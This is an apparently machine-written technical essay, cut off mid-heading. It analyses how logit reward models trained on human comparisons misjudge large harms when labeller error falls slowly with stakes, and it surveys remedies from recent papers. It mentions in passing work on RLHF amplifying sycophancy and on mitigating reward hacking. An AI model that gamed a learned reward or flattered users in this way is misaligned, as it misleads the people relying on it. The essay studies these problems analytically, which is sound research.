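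They also gave 90 labellers hidden questions whose answers were treated as known. People who got all of these right were more accurate on the rest of the job, and the questions separated good labellers from bad ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". The experiment shows how to find careful labellers, but it didn't vary pay, so it can't show whether a bonus makes people careful. The questions were pairs on which an existing reward model had high confidence. Such pairs are probably easy, and some of the "known" answers may be wrong, since people had agreed with the model on only a little over 90% of them in most of the datasets tested.

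A hidden-question bonus also raises what labellers themselves have at stake by the same amount on every pair, as long as they can't tell which pairs count. It might make them more careful overall without making them any more careful about drugs than about recipes. A company that wanted extra care on the more serious questions could announce a larger bonus for them, though *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) cautions that large bonuses don't necessarily bring better work.

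Decision time is a poor substitute for these checks because people often take longer when a choice is hard, as they do in chess. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked labellers' mouse movements as they read and found that they reread an answer in about half of all comparisons. Labellers agreed more on comparisons where people reread, but less on those where people took a long time.

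### Agreement on serious questions

Labellers might agree more about serious questions if reading about high stakes made them more careful. The evidence is mixed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate, on five-point scales, 360 AI answers to invented messages from people with mild, moderate or severe symptoms. The ratings differed from their average by 0.51 points for mild cases, 0.50 for moderate and 0.55 for severe. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about attention deficit disorder, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

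Much of this disagreement was about standards. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers the same low mark for respecting the limits of an AI's role, and explained in an interview that an answer deserved a high mark only if the AI reminded users that it was not a professional. Another thought recommending professional help was enough. Both applied their standards consistently, so it would be wrong to treat either one's ratings as noise. Severe cases may also be harder to judge.

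Other data suggest the opposite. In *DisaBench* (2026), people who rated AI answers for harm to disabled users agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared AI-written research reports agreed more about law and science than about the arts or daily life. Physical harm and law are arguably more serious, but judgments about them are also easier to check against facts.

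Some labels may not reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compare labellers to survey respondents who give an opinion because they were asked, then give a different one a few months later. They think this is more likely with contested values than with clear differences in quality. When they dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so at least part of it was bias. If it had been only random noise around the right answer, dropping those raters should have changed few verdicts except the close ones.

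### When an AI offers an answer

Labellers who don't know the answer could ask an AI, and financial incentives don't fully stop people from relying on bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They picked questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. The table shows the results of one of these three experiments, in which participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer. The last column is what remains after the other two.

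| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without the AI, money didn't help people get more answers right, but it stopped some of them from guessing. With the AI, money raised the share of right answers by about half, and people asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They still almost never said "I don't know". Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, while saying "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

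The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically. When people also had to rate their confidence on a 100-point scale, the AI raised it from 30 to 76 with no money at stake, and from 38 to 74 with money at stake. Some of the improvement with money may have come from people looking answers up elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record.

The researchers chose questions on which the AI failed, so these error rates don't measure how often AI advice is wrong. Newer models got most of the questions right fairly often, and a labeller who relied on a good model might well make fewer errors. But when the advice is wrong, labellers who use the same AI will tend to make the same mistake and feel sure of it, so their labels will look like strong evidence of a preference.

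### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the described stakes of a comparison and measured how often labellers chose the worse answer. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Labellers could compare two answers to a question about how much of a liquid to use for 14 kilograms at 1.5 ml per kilogram, where one answer correctly gives 21 ml and the other gives 24 ml. Some labellers would be told that the liquid is vinegar for a batch of pickles, and others that it is an invented medicine for a child. The rest of the wording, the numbers and the mistake would be identical, so the question would be equally hard in both versions.

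The wrong answer should be too high in half the pairs and too low in the other half. Otherwise, labellers who chose the smaller dose of medicine to be safe would raise or lower their measured accuracy without checking anything. Some pairs should contain an obvious mistake and others a subtle one, and a few pairs should appear twice to separate noise from bias.

Pay should vary too, with some labellers getting a flat fee and others a bonus for each correct choice, so that the experiment can estimate b₃. It would also help to give some people only medicine questions and others a mixture of medicine and pickle questions, because people with limited attention might take more care over the medicine questions only when they can take less care over the pickle questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 16%, the experiment would need roughly 1,450 independent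 judgements in each of the two conditions being compared. Detecting whether that fall differs between flat pay and a bonus would take several times as many.

Suppose labellers on flat pay made as many errors about the medicine as about the pickles. If a bonus reduced both kinds of error, the labellers could evidently do better, but the description alone was not enough to make them try. If even a large bonus made no difference, the problem would more likely be skill, and better instructions or a calculator might help more than money.

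## How a wrong assumption about stakes distorts learned rewards

Nobody has measured the stakes exponent of people who compare AI answers for a living, but we can calculate the errors a standard learner would make at any given exponent. The learner in these calculations assumes a fixed β that fits people's small choices. The calculations treat people's errors as random and free of bias, so the results understate how wrong the learner would be with real people.

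### A large harm learned as a smaller one

A logit learner infers how much people care about something from how consistently they choose it. Someone who never made mistakes would take a free $2 as reliably as a free $2,000, so the learner could infer which outcomes they preferred but not by how much. Mistakes supply the missing information. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove in *Human irrationality* that in some situations a logit chooser's behaviour reveals the whole reward function while a perfect chooser's reveals nothing. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves perfect demonstrators out of its analysis for a similar reason. But a learner can infer the strength of a preference from error rates only if it correctly models how those rates depend on what is at stake.

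Suppose one outcome is a small benefit worth 1 and another is a harm of 100. If the stakes exponent is 0.5, the log-odds of avoiding the harm are only 10 times the log-odds of choosing the benefit. A learner with a fixed β assumes log-odds are proportional to reward, so it estimates the harm at 10. It would then accept 20 small benefits that come with one such harm, because it calculates a net gain of 10, when the true result is a net loss of 80.

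In general, the learner values a harm of size H at H^k, where k is the stakes exponent. If k is below 1, the learner will wrongly accept the harm in exchange for n benefits of size 1 whenever n is between H^k and H. A different fixed β doesn't help, because it multiplies the learned values of the benefit and the harm by the same number. If k is above 1, the learner exaggerates the harm. If k is 1.25, for example, it values a harm of size 100 at 316, so it turns down 200 benefits of size 1 even though they outweigh the harm.

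The same mistake leads the learner to accept bad gambles. An action that usually brings the small benefit but occasionally causes the harm is worth taking only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. The table shows the highest chance of harm that the learner would accept.

| Stakes exponent | Learned size of a harm of 100 | Highest chance of harm the learner accepts |
|---|---|---|
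| 1.25 | 316 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

The credit card records gave an exponent of about 0.5, and several of the experiments on perception and games gave about 0.15.

These calculations assume unlimited data. If people choose the small benefit 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), the logit model gives log-odds of 10 for avoiding a harm ten times as large. People would then fail to avoid the harm about once in 22,000 choices, and nobody repeats a comparison that often. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers. A reward model therefore has to pool evidence from similar pairs. If those pairs contain no errors, the data put no upper limit on the reward gap, and its learned size depends on things like how long the developers train the model. The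 reward model can thus underestimate large harms even if people's choices follow the logit model perfectly.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two pairs of answers. The worse answer contains an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. If nearly everybody picks the better answer in both pairs, the logit model assigns the two improvements equal importance. They also prove that no method can reliably identify the best available language model using only data on which answers people prefer, because it has no way to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

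As a direct measure of importance, five labellers stated how much they would pay to get the better answer in over 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer people preferred. Part of that advantage arose because only the first model had been trained on payment amounts. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, if consistency were a good measure of importance, the second model should have predicted the amounts more accurately than it did.

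### Scores that depend on which pairs people compare

The logit model gives each outcome a single score, so its log-odds must add up. If A beats B with log-odds of 2 and B beats C with log-odds of 2, then A must beat C with log-odds of 4. The true log-odds don't add up this way when the stakes exponent is anything other than 1. Suppose they equal the square root of the gap in value, and A, B and C are worth 8, 4 and 0. The two small gaps each give log-odds of 2, but the gap between A and C gives only 2.8. No set of scores fits all three pairs, so the learner has to compromise, and the most frequent pairs in the data have the most influence.

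A wrong assumption about stakes can even put outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose labellers compare an answer worth 9 with one worth 0, and prefer the better one with log-odds of 3. They compare an answer worth 8 only with one worth 4, and compare the answer worth 4 with the worthless one, preferring the better answer with log-odds of 2 each time. If the worthless answer scores 0, the learner gives the answer worth 9 a score of 3 and the answer worth 8 a score of 2 + 2 = 4, so it ranks the worse answer higher. More comparisons of the same pairs would only increase the learner's confidence in this order. Enough direct comparisons between the top two answers would correct the order.

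Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, found similar reversals with a different cause. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. The language model implicitly scores each answer, but one with limited flexibility can't produce every set of scores. Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO then learns the scores whose predictions come closest to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

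In their example, three answers are worth 2, 3 and 1, and the model has one adjustable number. Raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, training raises the first answer's score, which lowers the score of the second answer, the best of the three. The trained model then performs worse on average than it did before training, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the logit model exactly. With a wrong stakes exponent, as with an inflexible model, no available scores fit the data, so the result depends on the mix of comparisons.

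*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives another example, with four answers in two groups. Comparisons between the groups favour the first group in average log-odds, but the best-fitting logit scores rate it lower on average. The preferences in this example are circular, since people choose b over d, d over c and c over b. Noise that merely falls too slowly as the stakes rise doesn't produce circular preferences, so the example shows a problem with the logit fit in general more than a problem with stakes.

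### When the truth fits worse than indifference

A learner that can choose any reward function will choose the compressed values, because they best fit the observed error rates. But designers often limit the learner to a few candidate functions, and it may then reject the true one.

For credit card customers who stood to lose more than $300 a year, the β that fits customers with almost nothing at stake predicts log-odds of 12.6 for having the right card, yet 30 of these 472 customers had the wrong one. A learner might have two candidate explanations. Either customers want to save money and choose with that β, or they don't care which card they have and pick at random.

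The learner compares the explanations by the log probability each gives to the observed choices, measured in nats. If customers are indifferent, every choice has a probability of one half and scores −0.69 nats. If they want to save money, a right choice scores almost 0 and a wrong one scores −12.6. Each right choice therefore moves the true explanation, that customers want to save money, up 0.69 nats relative to indifference, while each wrong choice moves it down 11.9 nats, which takes 17 right choices to make up. The true explanation falls behind indifference if more than 5.5% of the choices are wrong.

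The actual error rate was 6.4%, so the true hypothesis has an average log loss of 0.80 nats per choice, 0.11 more than indifference. The difference adds up to about 51 nats over the whole group. A learner that started with even odds between the two hypotheses would end up favouring indifference by about 10²² to 1, even though 94% of these customers had the cheaper card.

The result for this group is fragile, because the two explanations would be roughly tied if four of the 30 customers had a good reason for their choice. It is more secure for the 8,908 customers with $100 to $200 at stake. A fixed β predicts log-odds of 6.3 for them, so the truth fits their choices worse than indifference does once the error rate exceeds 11%, and the actual rate was 17%. The truth fits slightly better than indifference in the two groups with less than $50 at stake, but worse in the four groups with more at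 stake and worse overall.

How soon this happens depends on the exponent and on how accurate people are initially. If people err 27% of the time at stakes of 1 and the exponent is 0.5, the true reward always fits their choices better than indifference does. With an exponent of 0.15, it fits worse once the stakes have risen by a factor of about 2.6. The credit card customers had a higher exponent, but their error rate started at 37%, and the fixed β still predicted almost perfect choices at the highest stakes.

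### Too much confidence in a few choices

When the assumed β is too high, each choice also changes the learner's mind more than it should. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, explains why in three propositions:

- If people always choose perfectly, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes.
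- As the assumed β rises, the learner becomes more confident and concentrates its belief on fewer reward functions.
- If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The third proposition follows directly from the logit formula. The probability of a choice is exp(β × its reward) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. That sum includes the best option, so

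P(mistake, given the true rewards) ≤ exp(−β × loss),

where the loss is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one.

Suppose a learner is inferring which of two options someone prefers, given that the gap between them is 1. The person's true β is 1, so they err 27% of the time. If they make five choices, there is about a one in eight chance that most of them will be wrong. If three are wrong and two are right, a learner that assumes a β of 1 will assign 73% probability to the wrong answer, while one that assumes a β of 5 will assign it 99.3%.

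In this simple case, more data would correct both learners. The problem gets worse at higher stakes if the exponent is below 1, because a β that fits small choices is then too high for large ones, and the learner overreacts most to mistakes about the things that matter most. In the compression example, people fail to avoid the harm once in 22,000 choices, but with a fixed β of 1, the true rewards imply a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴. After one such mistake, the learner would need to see more than 140 correct choices at the same stakes before the true rewards seemed as likely as the hypothesis that the person is indifferent.

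Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect with simulated people on gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square. The learner had 1,000 candidate reward functions and received five pieces of feedback. When it assumed a β of 1 and the people were much noisier than it assumed, it did much worse than a learner with the right β. The gap was far smaller when the people were more consistent than it assumed.

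Seven real people also gave both demonstrations and comparisons. The controls were deliberately slippery, which made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β to each kind of feedback worked better than the default of 1 on the demonstrations and no worse on the comparisons, where people made few mistakes anyway. Seven people is too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much the same asymmetry with a different learning method. The researchers simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained the method on each demonstrator using each of the four values as the assumed β. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it treated demonstrators as less rational than they were.

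Assuming a β that is too low can still make learning worse. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the learner could choose whether to ask for a demonstration, a comparison or an instruction to stop. The simulated people were very good at comparisons, with a β of 10, and poor at demonstrations, with a β of 0.1. A learner that assumed a β of 1 for all three misjudged how informative each kind of question would be and asked the wrong ones.

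### Which conclusions survive

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour is enough to learn a mostly accurate reward function. They write that if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice, since nobody will ever have a perfect model of people.

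*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) considers a person who acts in an environment with many states, or situations. The person's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner is given this exact policy, as if it had unlimited data, and looks for a reward function that would produce it under the assumed model. In the logit model, the reward of an action includes the rewards that follow from it if the person acts optimally afterwards.

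In their Theorem 3.2, a learner assumes the logit model with some β. The learned reward function is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly if and only if the person also follows the logit model with a β that is the same in every state, though not necessarily the β the learner assumed. This generalizes the point that a different fixed β multiplies every reward by the same number.

The person's β may also depend on the reward function as a whole. If doubling every payoff halves β in every state, the ranking stays the same. The ranking is therefore preserved if people have a fixed capacity for attention or adapt to the range of values on offer, as long as the low-stakes and high-stakes choices in the data share one β. Reward learning depends on the exponent between choices in the same dataset, not the exponent between a badly paid session and a well-paid one.

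Noise can still do harm despite Theorem 3.2, because real data are limited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a test in which simulated labellers compared behaviour in a gridworld. Making their choices slightly noisier, by raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1, didn't affect the results. Doubling the temperature made the results worse, perhaps simply because noisier labels carry less information.

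The scale of the rewards can also matter once they have been learned. In the last step of RLHF, developers usually train the model to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the model will change more. This is probably a minor problem, because developers tune the size of the penalty anyway.

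If β varies from state to state, the learner can rank policies wrongly, but Theorem 3.1 provides a weaker guarantee. Suppose the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best action more often than any worse one. Then the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one in that environment. People choosing between two options meet this condition at any stakes exponent if they are right more than half the time. The students in Nairobi who thought the ball cost 10 shillings would not meet it, since their most common answer was wrong.

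In the experiments in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the simulated labellers' chance of preferring the better behaviour rose in a straight line with the gap in reward, but most of the learning methods assumed the logit curve. Most of those methods performed significantly worse. One still learned useful behaviour because it correctly identified which of two policies was better, even though its estimates of how much better were unreliable.

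### Why the guarantee doesn't cover sums

The compression problem can arise even when Theorem 3.1 applies. People chose the small benefits more often than not and nearly always avoided the harm, so the best action was the likeliest in every state. The learned rewards therefore recommend the right action in each of those choices, as the theorem guarantees. They go wrong only when the 20 benefits and the harm come as a package, which is a new decision in an environment where actions have different consequences. Skalse and Abate show that no such guarantee holds in new environments of that kind, even if the learner's model of behaviour is correct.

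The learned rewards can also mislead in the original environment if a system can't get everything right. One policy might collect all 20 benefits but fail to avoid the harm, while another avoids the harm but misses the benefits. The first falls short of a perfect score by 100 and the second by 20, so the second is much better. But if the learned value of the harm is 10 instead of 100, the first seems to fall short by only 10, and the learner prefers it.

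This kind of trade-off occurs in language models. Whitfill and Slocum tracked a model's fit to 100 comparisons held out from a DPO training run. The fit improved overall but got worse on 27% of them. Training had improved some answers in ways that made others worse, so the relative sizes of the rewards mattered even though the model would later answer one prompt at a time.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

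The theorems establish which errors are safe, but not how bad the others are. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of nats by which the assumed model predicts behaviour worse than the true one. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and learned parameters.

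The first result is that, for any set of demonstrations with a continuous range of actions, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible.

A learner can infer the wrong preferences when a person has a quirk that affects only the actions in the data. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether they like high or low numbers. The learner sees one choice, which is high. Now suppose that people who strongly like low numbers are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick from a tiny interval around that number. If the interval is small enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it explains the observed choice. A learner that doesn't account for the quirk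 will infer that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases too contrived to be likely in practice.

Their second result limits the damage under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. The strength of the condition is a number c, and the result is

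average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

A more accurate model of how people choose lowers the upper limit on the error in the learned reward. In tests on three gridworlds, the simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping off course. The reward error grew steadily as the model diverged further from their behavior.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players must land a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was from these demonstrations, and its estimate improved as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour.

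The compression example is much less contrived than the quirk, yet the second result barely limits the error in its learned reward. Given the true reward for the harm, a learner with a fixed β of 1 predicts log-odds of 100, while the true log-odds are 10. Both figures mean that people almost never make a mistake, so the divergence is only 0.004 nats, about the same as from predicting that a fair coin will land heads 54.5% of the time. But the learner values the harm at 10 instead of 100. The limit is loose because c depends on how quickly the predicted probabilities change with the reward, and they barely change when a choice is nearly certain. A model can therefore predict high-stakes choices very well and still be useless for measuring the stakes.

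Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by squared distance. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 produces a large squared distance from the original but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while reversing a very weak preference produces a very small distance but reverses the ranking. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined.

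Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1, ignores overall scale, and equals 0 only if the two functions rank all policies alike. By this measure, the guarantees largely disappear. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including the logit model, two reward functions can be almost 1 apart and still produce nearly identical behaviour. Even a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 between the learned and true rewards.

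These are worst cases, and some matter less than they appear to. People who barely care which of two things happens will behave almost the same way whichever they prefer, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the learned preference. But they lose little, by their own standards, if a machine gets that preference wrong. A distance that ignores scale can't reflect how small the loss is. Compression is more worrying because it affects outcomes that people care about a great deal.

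Chan, Critch and Dragan studied more typical cases by simulating people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner received up to 30 steps of behaviour from each starting state. When it treated a biased person as merely noisy, its estimate of the reward was sometimes worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its initial beliefs.

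In one simulated gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The logit learner therefore assigns the small reward almost the same value as the big one. A learner that models the person as short-sighted usually does much better, even with a wrong estimate of how short-sighted they are. The simulations show that learning with a wrong error model can be worse than having no data. But they tested biases, not errors that fall too slowly as the stakes rise, so they don't show how often a wrong exponent would be worse than no data.

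### When the distortion is harmless

A fixed β does little harm if all the comparisons have similar stakes, because almost any smooth relation between stakes and errors is close to a straight line over a short enough range. When one gap is twice as large as another, a learner with a fixed β estimates it as 1.4 times as large if the exponent is 0.5, a modest error that will rarely change a decision. If the exponent is 0.15, the estimate falls to 1.1 times. So if people respond to stakes as weakly as they did in the laboratory, stakes have to differ by less than a factor of two to count as similar.

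A learner with a wrong assumption about stakes can still learn correct rewards if the comparisons in its data have similar stakes, even if its final decisions have much higher ones. For example, if labellers only compare outcomes one unit apart, the learner can add up 100 of these steps and correctly value the difference between the first and last outcomes at 100. It gets this value wrong only if labellers also compare those two outcomes directly. Adding up steps requires a chain of intermediate outcomes, which may not exist between a correct dose of a drug and a fatal one.

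The distortion also doesn't matter when the system only has to choose between the same options that people compared, and can make each choice separately. A program that sorts photographs into better and worse ones only needs to get the order right. The distortion doesn't matter either if a harm is so large that it outweighs the benefits even after the distortion shrinks it. At an exponent of 0.5, the learner treats a harm of 10,000 as only 100, which still outweighs 20 small benefits.

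A model that only summarises news articles probably meets the first condition fairly well, but a general assistant doesn't, because the same labels cover recipes and drug doses, and training can give it habits that affect both. Suppose answering confidently without mentioning doubts makes most answers slightly better, but when the answer is a wrong dose, it does 100 times as much harm as it usually does good. The habit is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of answers cause that harm. With an exponent of 0.5, a learner with a fixed β would favour the habit even if up to 9% did.

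## Ways to let the error model depend on stakes

If the log-odds of a correct choice rise more slowly than the stakes, the obvious fix is to let β fall as the stakes rise. But a learner can't detect that fall from choices alone, because choices don't separate β from the size of the reward. The learner also doesn't know the stakes in advance, since they are themselves differences in the reward it has to estimate.

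### Two explanations of the same choices

Suppose people choose a small benefit with log-odds of 1 and avoid a harm with log-odds of 10. Two explanations fit equally well:

- The benefit is worth 1, the harm is worth 10, and β is 1 for both choices.
- The benefit is worth 1, the harm is worth 100, and β is 1 for the small choice and 0.1 for the large one.

More choices between the same options would never favour one explanation over the other. The problem is worse if every pair of options can have its own β. The learner could then take any reward function that puts the options in the right order, divide each pair's log-odds by the difference in reward, and get a set of βs that fits perfectly.

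*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies a model of this kind, in which β depends on how much attention people pay to each pair. In one example, β is ten times as high for comparisons of B with C as for comparisons of A with C. A logit learner that sees only these two comparisons ranks A above B only if A's true advantage over C is more than ten times B's.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning what they like. If an observer knows only that a person's average loss shrinks towards zero with experience, the observer can learn which action is best, but no method can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards. The observer can recover the sizes, up to a constant, by also assuming that the person's choices follow the logit model with a known β, so the information about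 size comes from this assumption about errors.

The circularity is less serious than it looks. If β depends only on the gap, the model becomes

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ × gapᵏ)),

where β₀ is the value of β at a gap of 1 and k is the stakes exponent. This is just a different curve from reward gaps to choice probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues call such curves link functions, and the main requirements are that they rise with the gap and treat the two options symmetrically. Each candidate reward function implies its own gaps and therefore its own βs, so the learner can test candidates in the usual way once somebody supplies k.

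Overlapping comparisons can sometimes reveal k, because log-odds add up across them only when k is 1. If people prefer A to B and B to C with log-odds of 2 each, and the two gaps are the same size, they would pick C over A 1.8% of the time with a fixed β (k = 1) and 5.6% of the time with k = 0.5. Telling these rates apart would take a few hundred answers to each pair, and preference datasets usually have only one. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the gap. If the difference between A and C were unusually hard to see, a researcher would mistake that difficulty for a low k.

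A more reliable way to measure k is to use choices where both the right answer and the stakes are known in advance, such as $1 and $100 versions of the same question. Known answers alone aren't enough, because they give an error rate without showing how much the labeller thought was at stake. Ratings of how much better one answer is and the time people take to decide also provide outside information, but each has weaknesses.

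### A floor under the error rate

The simplest remedy doesn't require any information about stakes. It assumes that people sometimes choose at random, however important the choice. With the 10% rate of random choice that Christiano and coworkers assumed in 2017, the formula is

P(better) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)) + 0.05.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that it resembles Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a small share of the data comes from some unrelated source.

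With the floor, every mistake has a probability of at least 5%, so it lowers the true explanation's log-likelihood by at most 3.0 nats, however much the person lost. For the credit card customers with more than $300 a year at stake, each wrong card now lowers it by 2.3 nats relative to indifference instead of 11.9, and four right cards make up for that instead of 17. Over the whole group, the true explanation's log-likelihood is now about 215 nats above that of indifference instead of 51 below.

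The floor helps much less with recovering the size of the rewards. If the exponent is 0.15, people fail to avoid a harm of 100 about 12% of the time. A learner estimates that harm at 2.0 times the small benefit without the floor and 2.2 times with it. If the exponent is 0.5, people fail to avoid the harm only once in 22,000 choices. With the floor, the formula can't predict an error rate below 5%, so a larger harm always fits slightly better and the data put no upper limit on its estimated size. The estimate depends heavily on whether people's real error rate is just above or just below the assumed floor.

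### Different βs for different feedback and labellers

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proposes a separate β for each kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people a known reward function, collected feedback based on it, and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. With five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. In their study with seven real people, the researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on a fifth.

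They also found that β affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. When simulated people were equally noisy in every kind of feedback, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β.

Ghosal and colleagues' procedure could be extended to account for stakes by using calibration rewards of several sizes. But it is hard to make people care about an invented reward, and telling somebody that a red square is worth 100 points instead of 1 doesn't make it matter 100 times as much to them. They acknowledge a more basic version of this problem, that their method assumes a researcher can get someone to adopt a given reward function.

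β can also depend on who answers which question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave each simulated teacher an area of expertise. β was 1 for comparisons at the centre of that area and fell away in a bell curve:

β = exp(−(scaled distance from the centre)²).

Four of these teachers trained simulated robots. Asking the teacher with the highest β each time, instead of a random one, raised the average score from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task. The second result is uncertain because scores varied enormously across only five runs. The researchers also told the algorithm every teacher's β, which would be impossible with real people. The gains came from asking better teachers, not from interpreting their answers more accurately.

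The formula is still useful because β depends on visible features of the question, not on the unknown reward. Similarly, a developer could let β depend on whether a question is about a recipe or a drug.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the best one to ask, though. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) shows that a teacher with a higher β can be less informative, because how often a teacher makes mistakes indicates how large the reward gap between the options is.

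*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets β change when people's attention changes. A person first demonstrates a task without guidance, then again after the robot directs their attention to features they neglected. The learner uses different βs for the two sets of demonstrations but assumes the same reward function for both. A low β for a neglected feature makes the learner slower to conclude that the person doesn't care about it. Higher stakes could plausibly direct attention in a similar way, but the researchers chose the βs using simulated feedback and didn't vary the stakes.

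### Lowering β when a choice looks biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model acts as a judge of the labellers. It estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and s controls how sharply β changes around it. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and s was 30, so β was 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for a choice with D = 0.5.

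Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. They simulated the labels, with three biased choices for every correct one. Before training, a language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. After training on the larger set, it answered 1.8% correctly with β fixed at 1 and 67.6% with the adjustable β. For the smaller set, the figures were about 10% with a fixed β and 49% with an adjustable one, but that test had only 21 questions.

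Lowering β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every choice worked about as badly as leaving it at 1, because a lower fixed β only widens the gap between the learner's scores for the two answers. If three-quarters of the labels favour the wrong answer, the log-odds of the right answer are −1.1. Fitting these labels with a β of 1 puts the right answer's score 1.1 below the wrong one's, and a β of 0.1 puts it 11 below. But if β is 0.05 for the biased choices and 0.95 for the correct ones, the same labels put the right answer 2.5 ahead.

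Horter and colleagues also tried a β that depended on how likely the question was to cause bias, but not on which answer the person chose. The trained model gave the right answer 9% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. A β that depends only on the stakes would have the same limitation, because its value would not depend on whether the person answered the question correctly.

The results depend heavily on the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds it recognised less than 55% of the time. On the smaller set the judge was 98% accurate, and a developer with such a good judge might do better to use its answers as the labels. With real labellers, the judge might also mistake an unusual taste for a bias and discount it. The researchers recognise this risk of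 paternalism, but they used simulated labels, so they couldn't measure how common it would be.

### Why bias needs a model of its own

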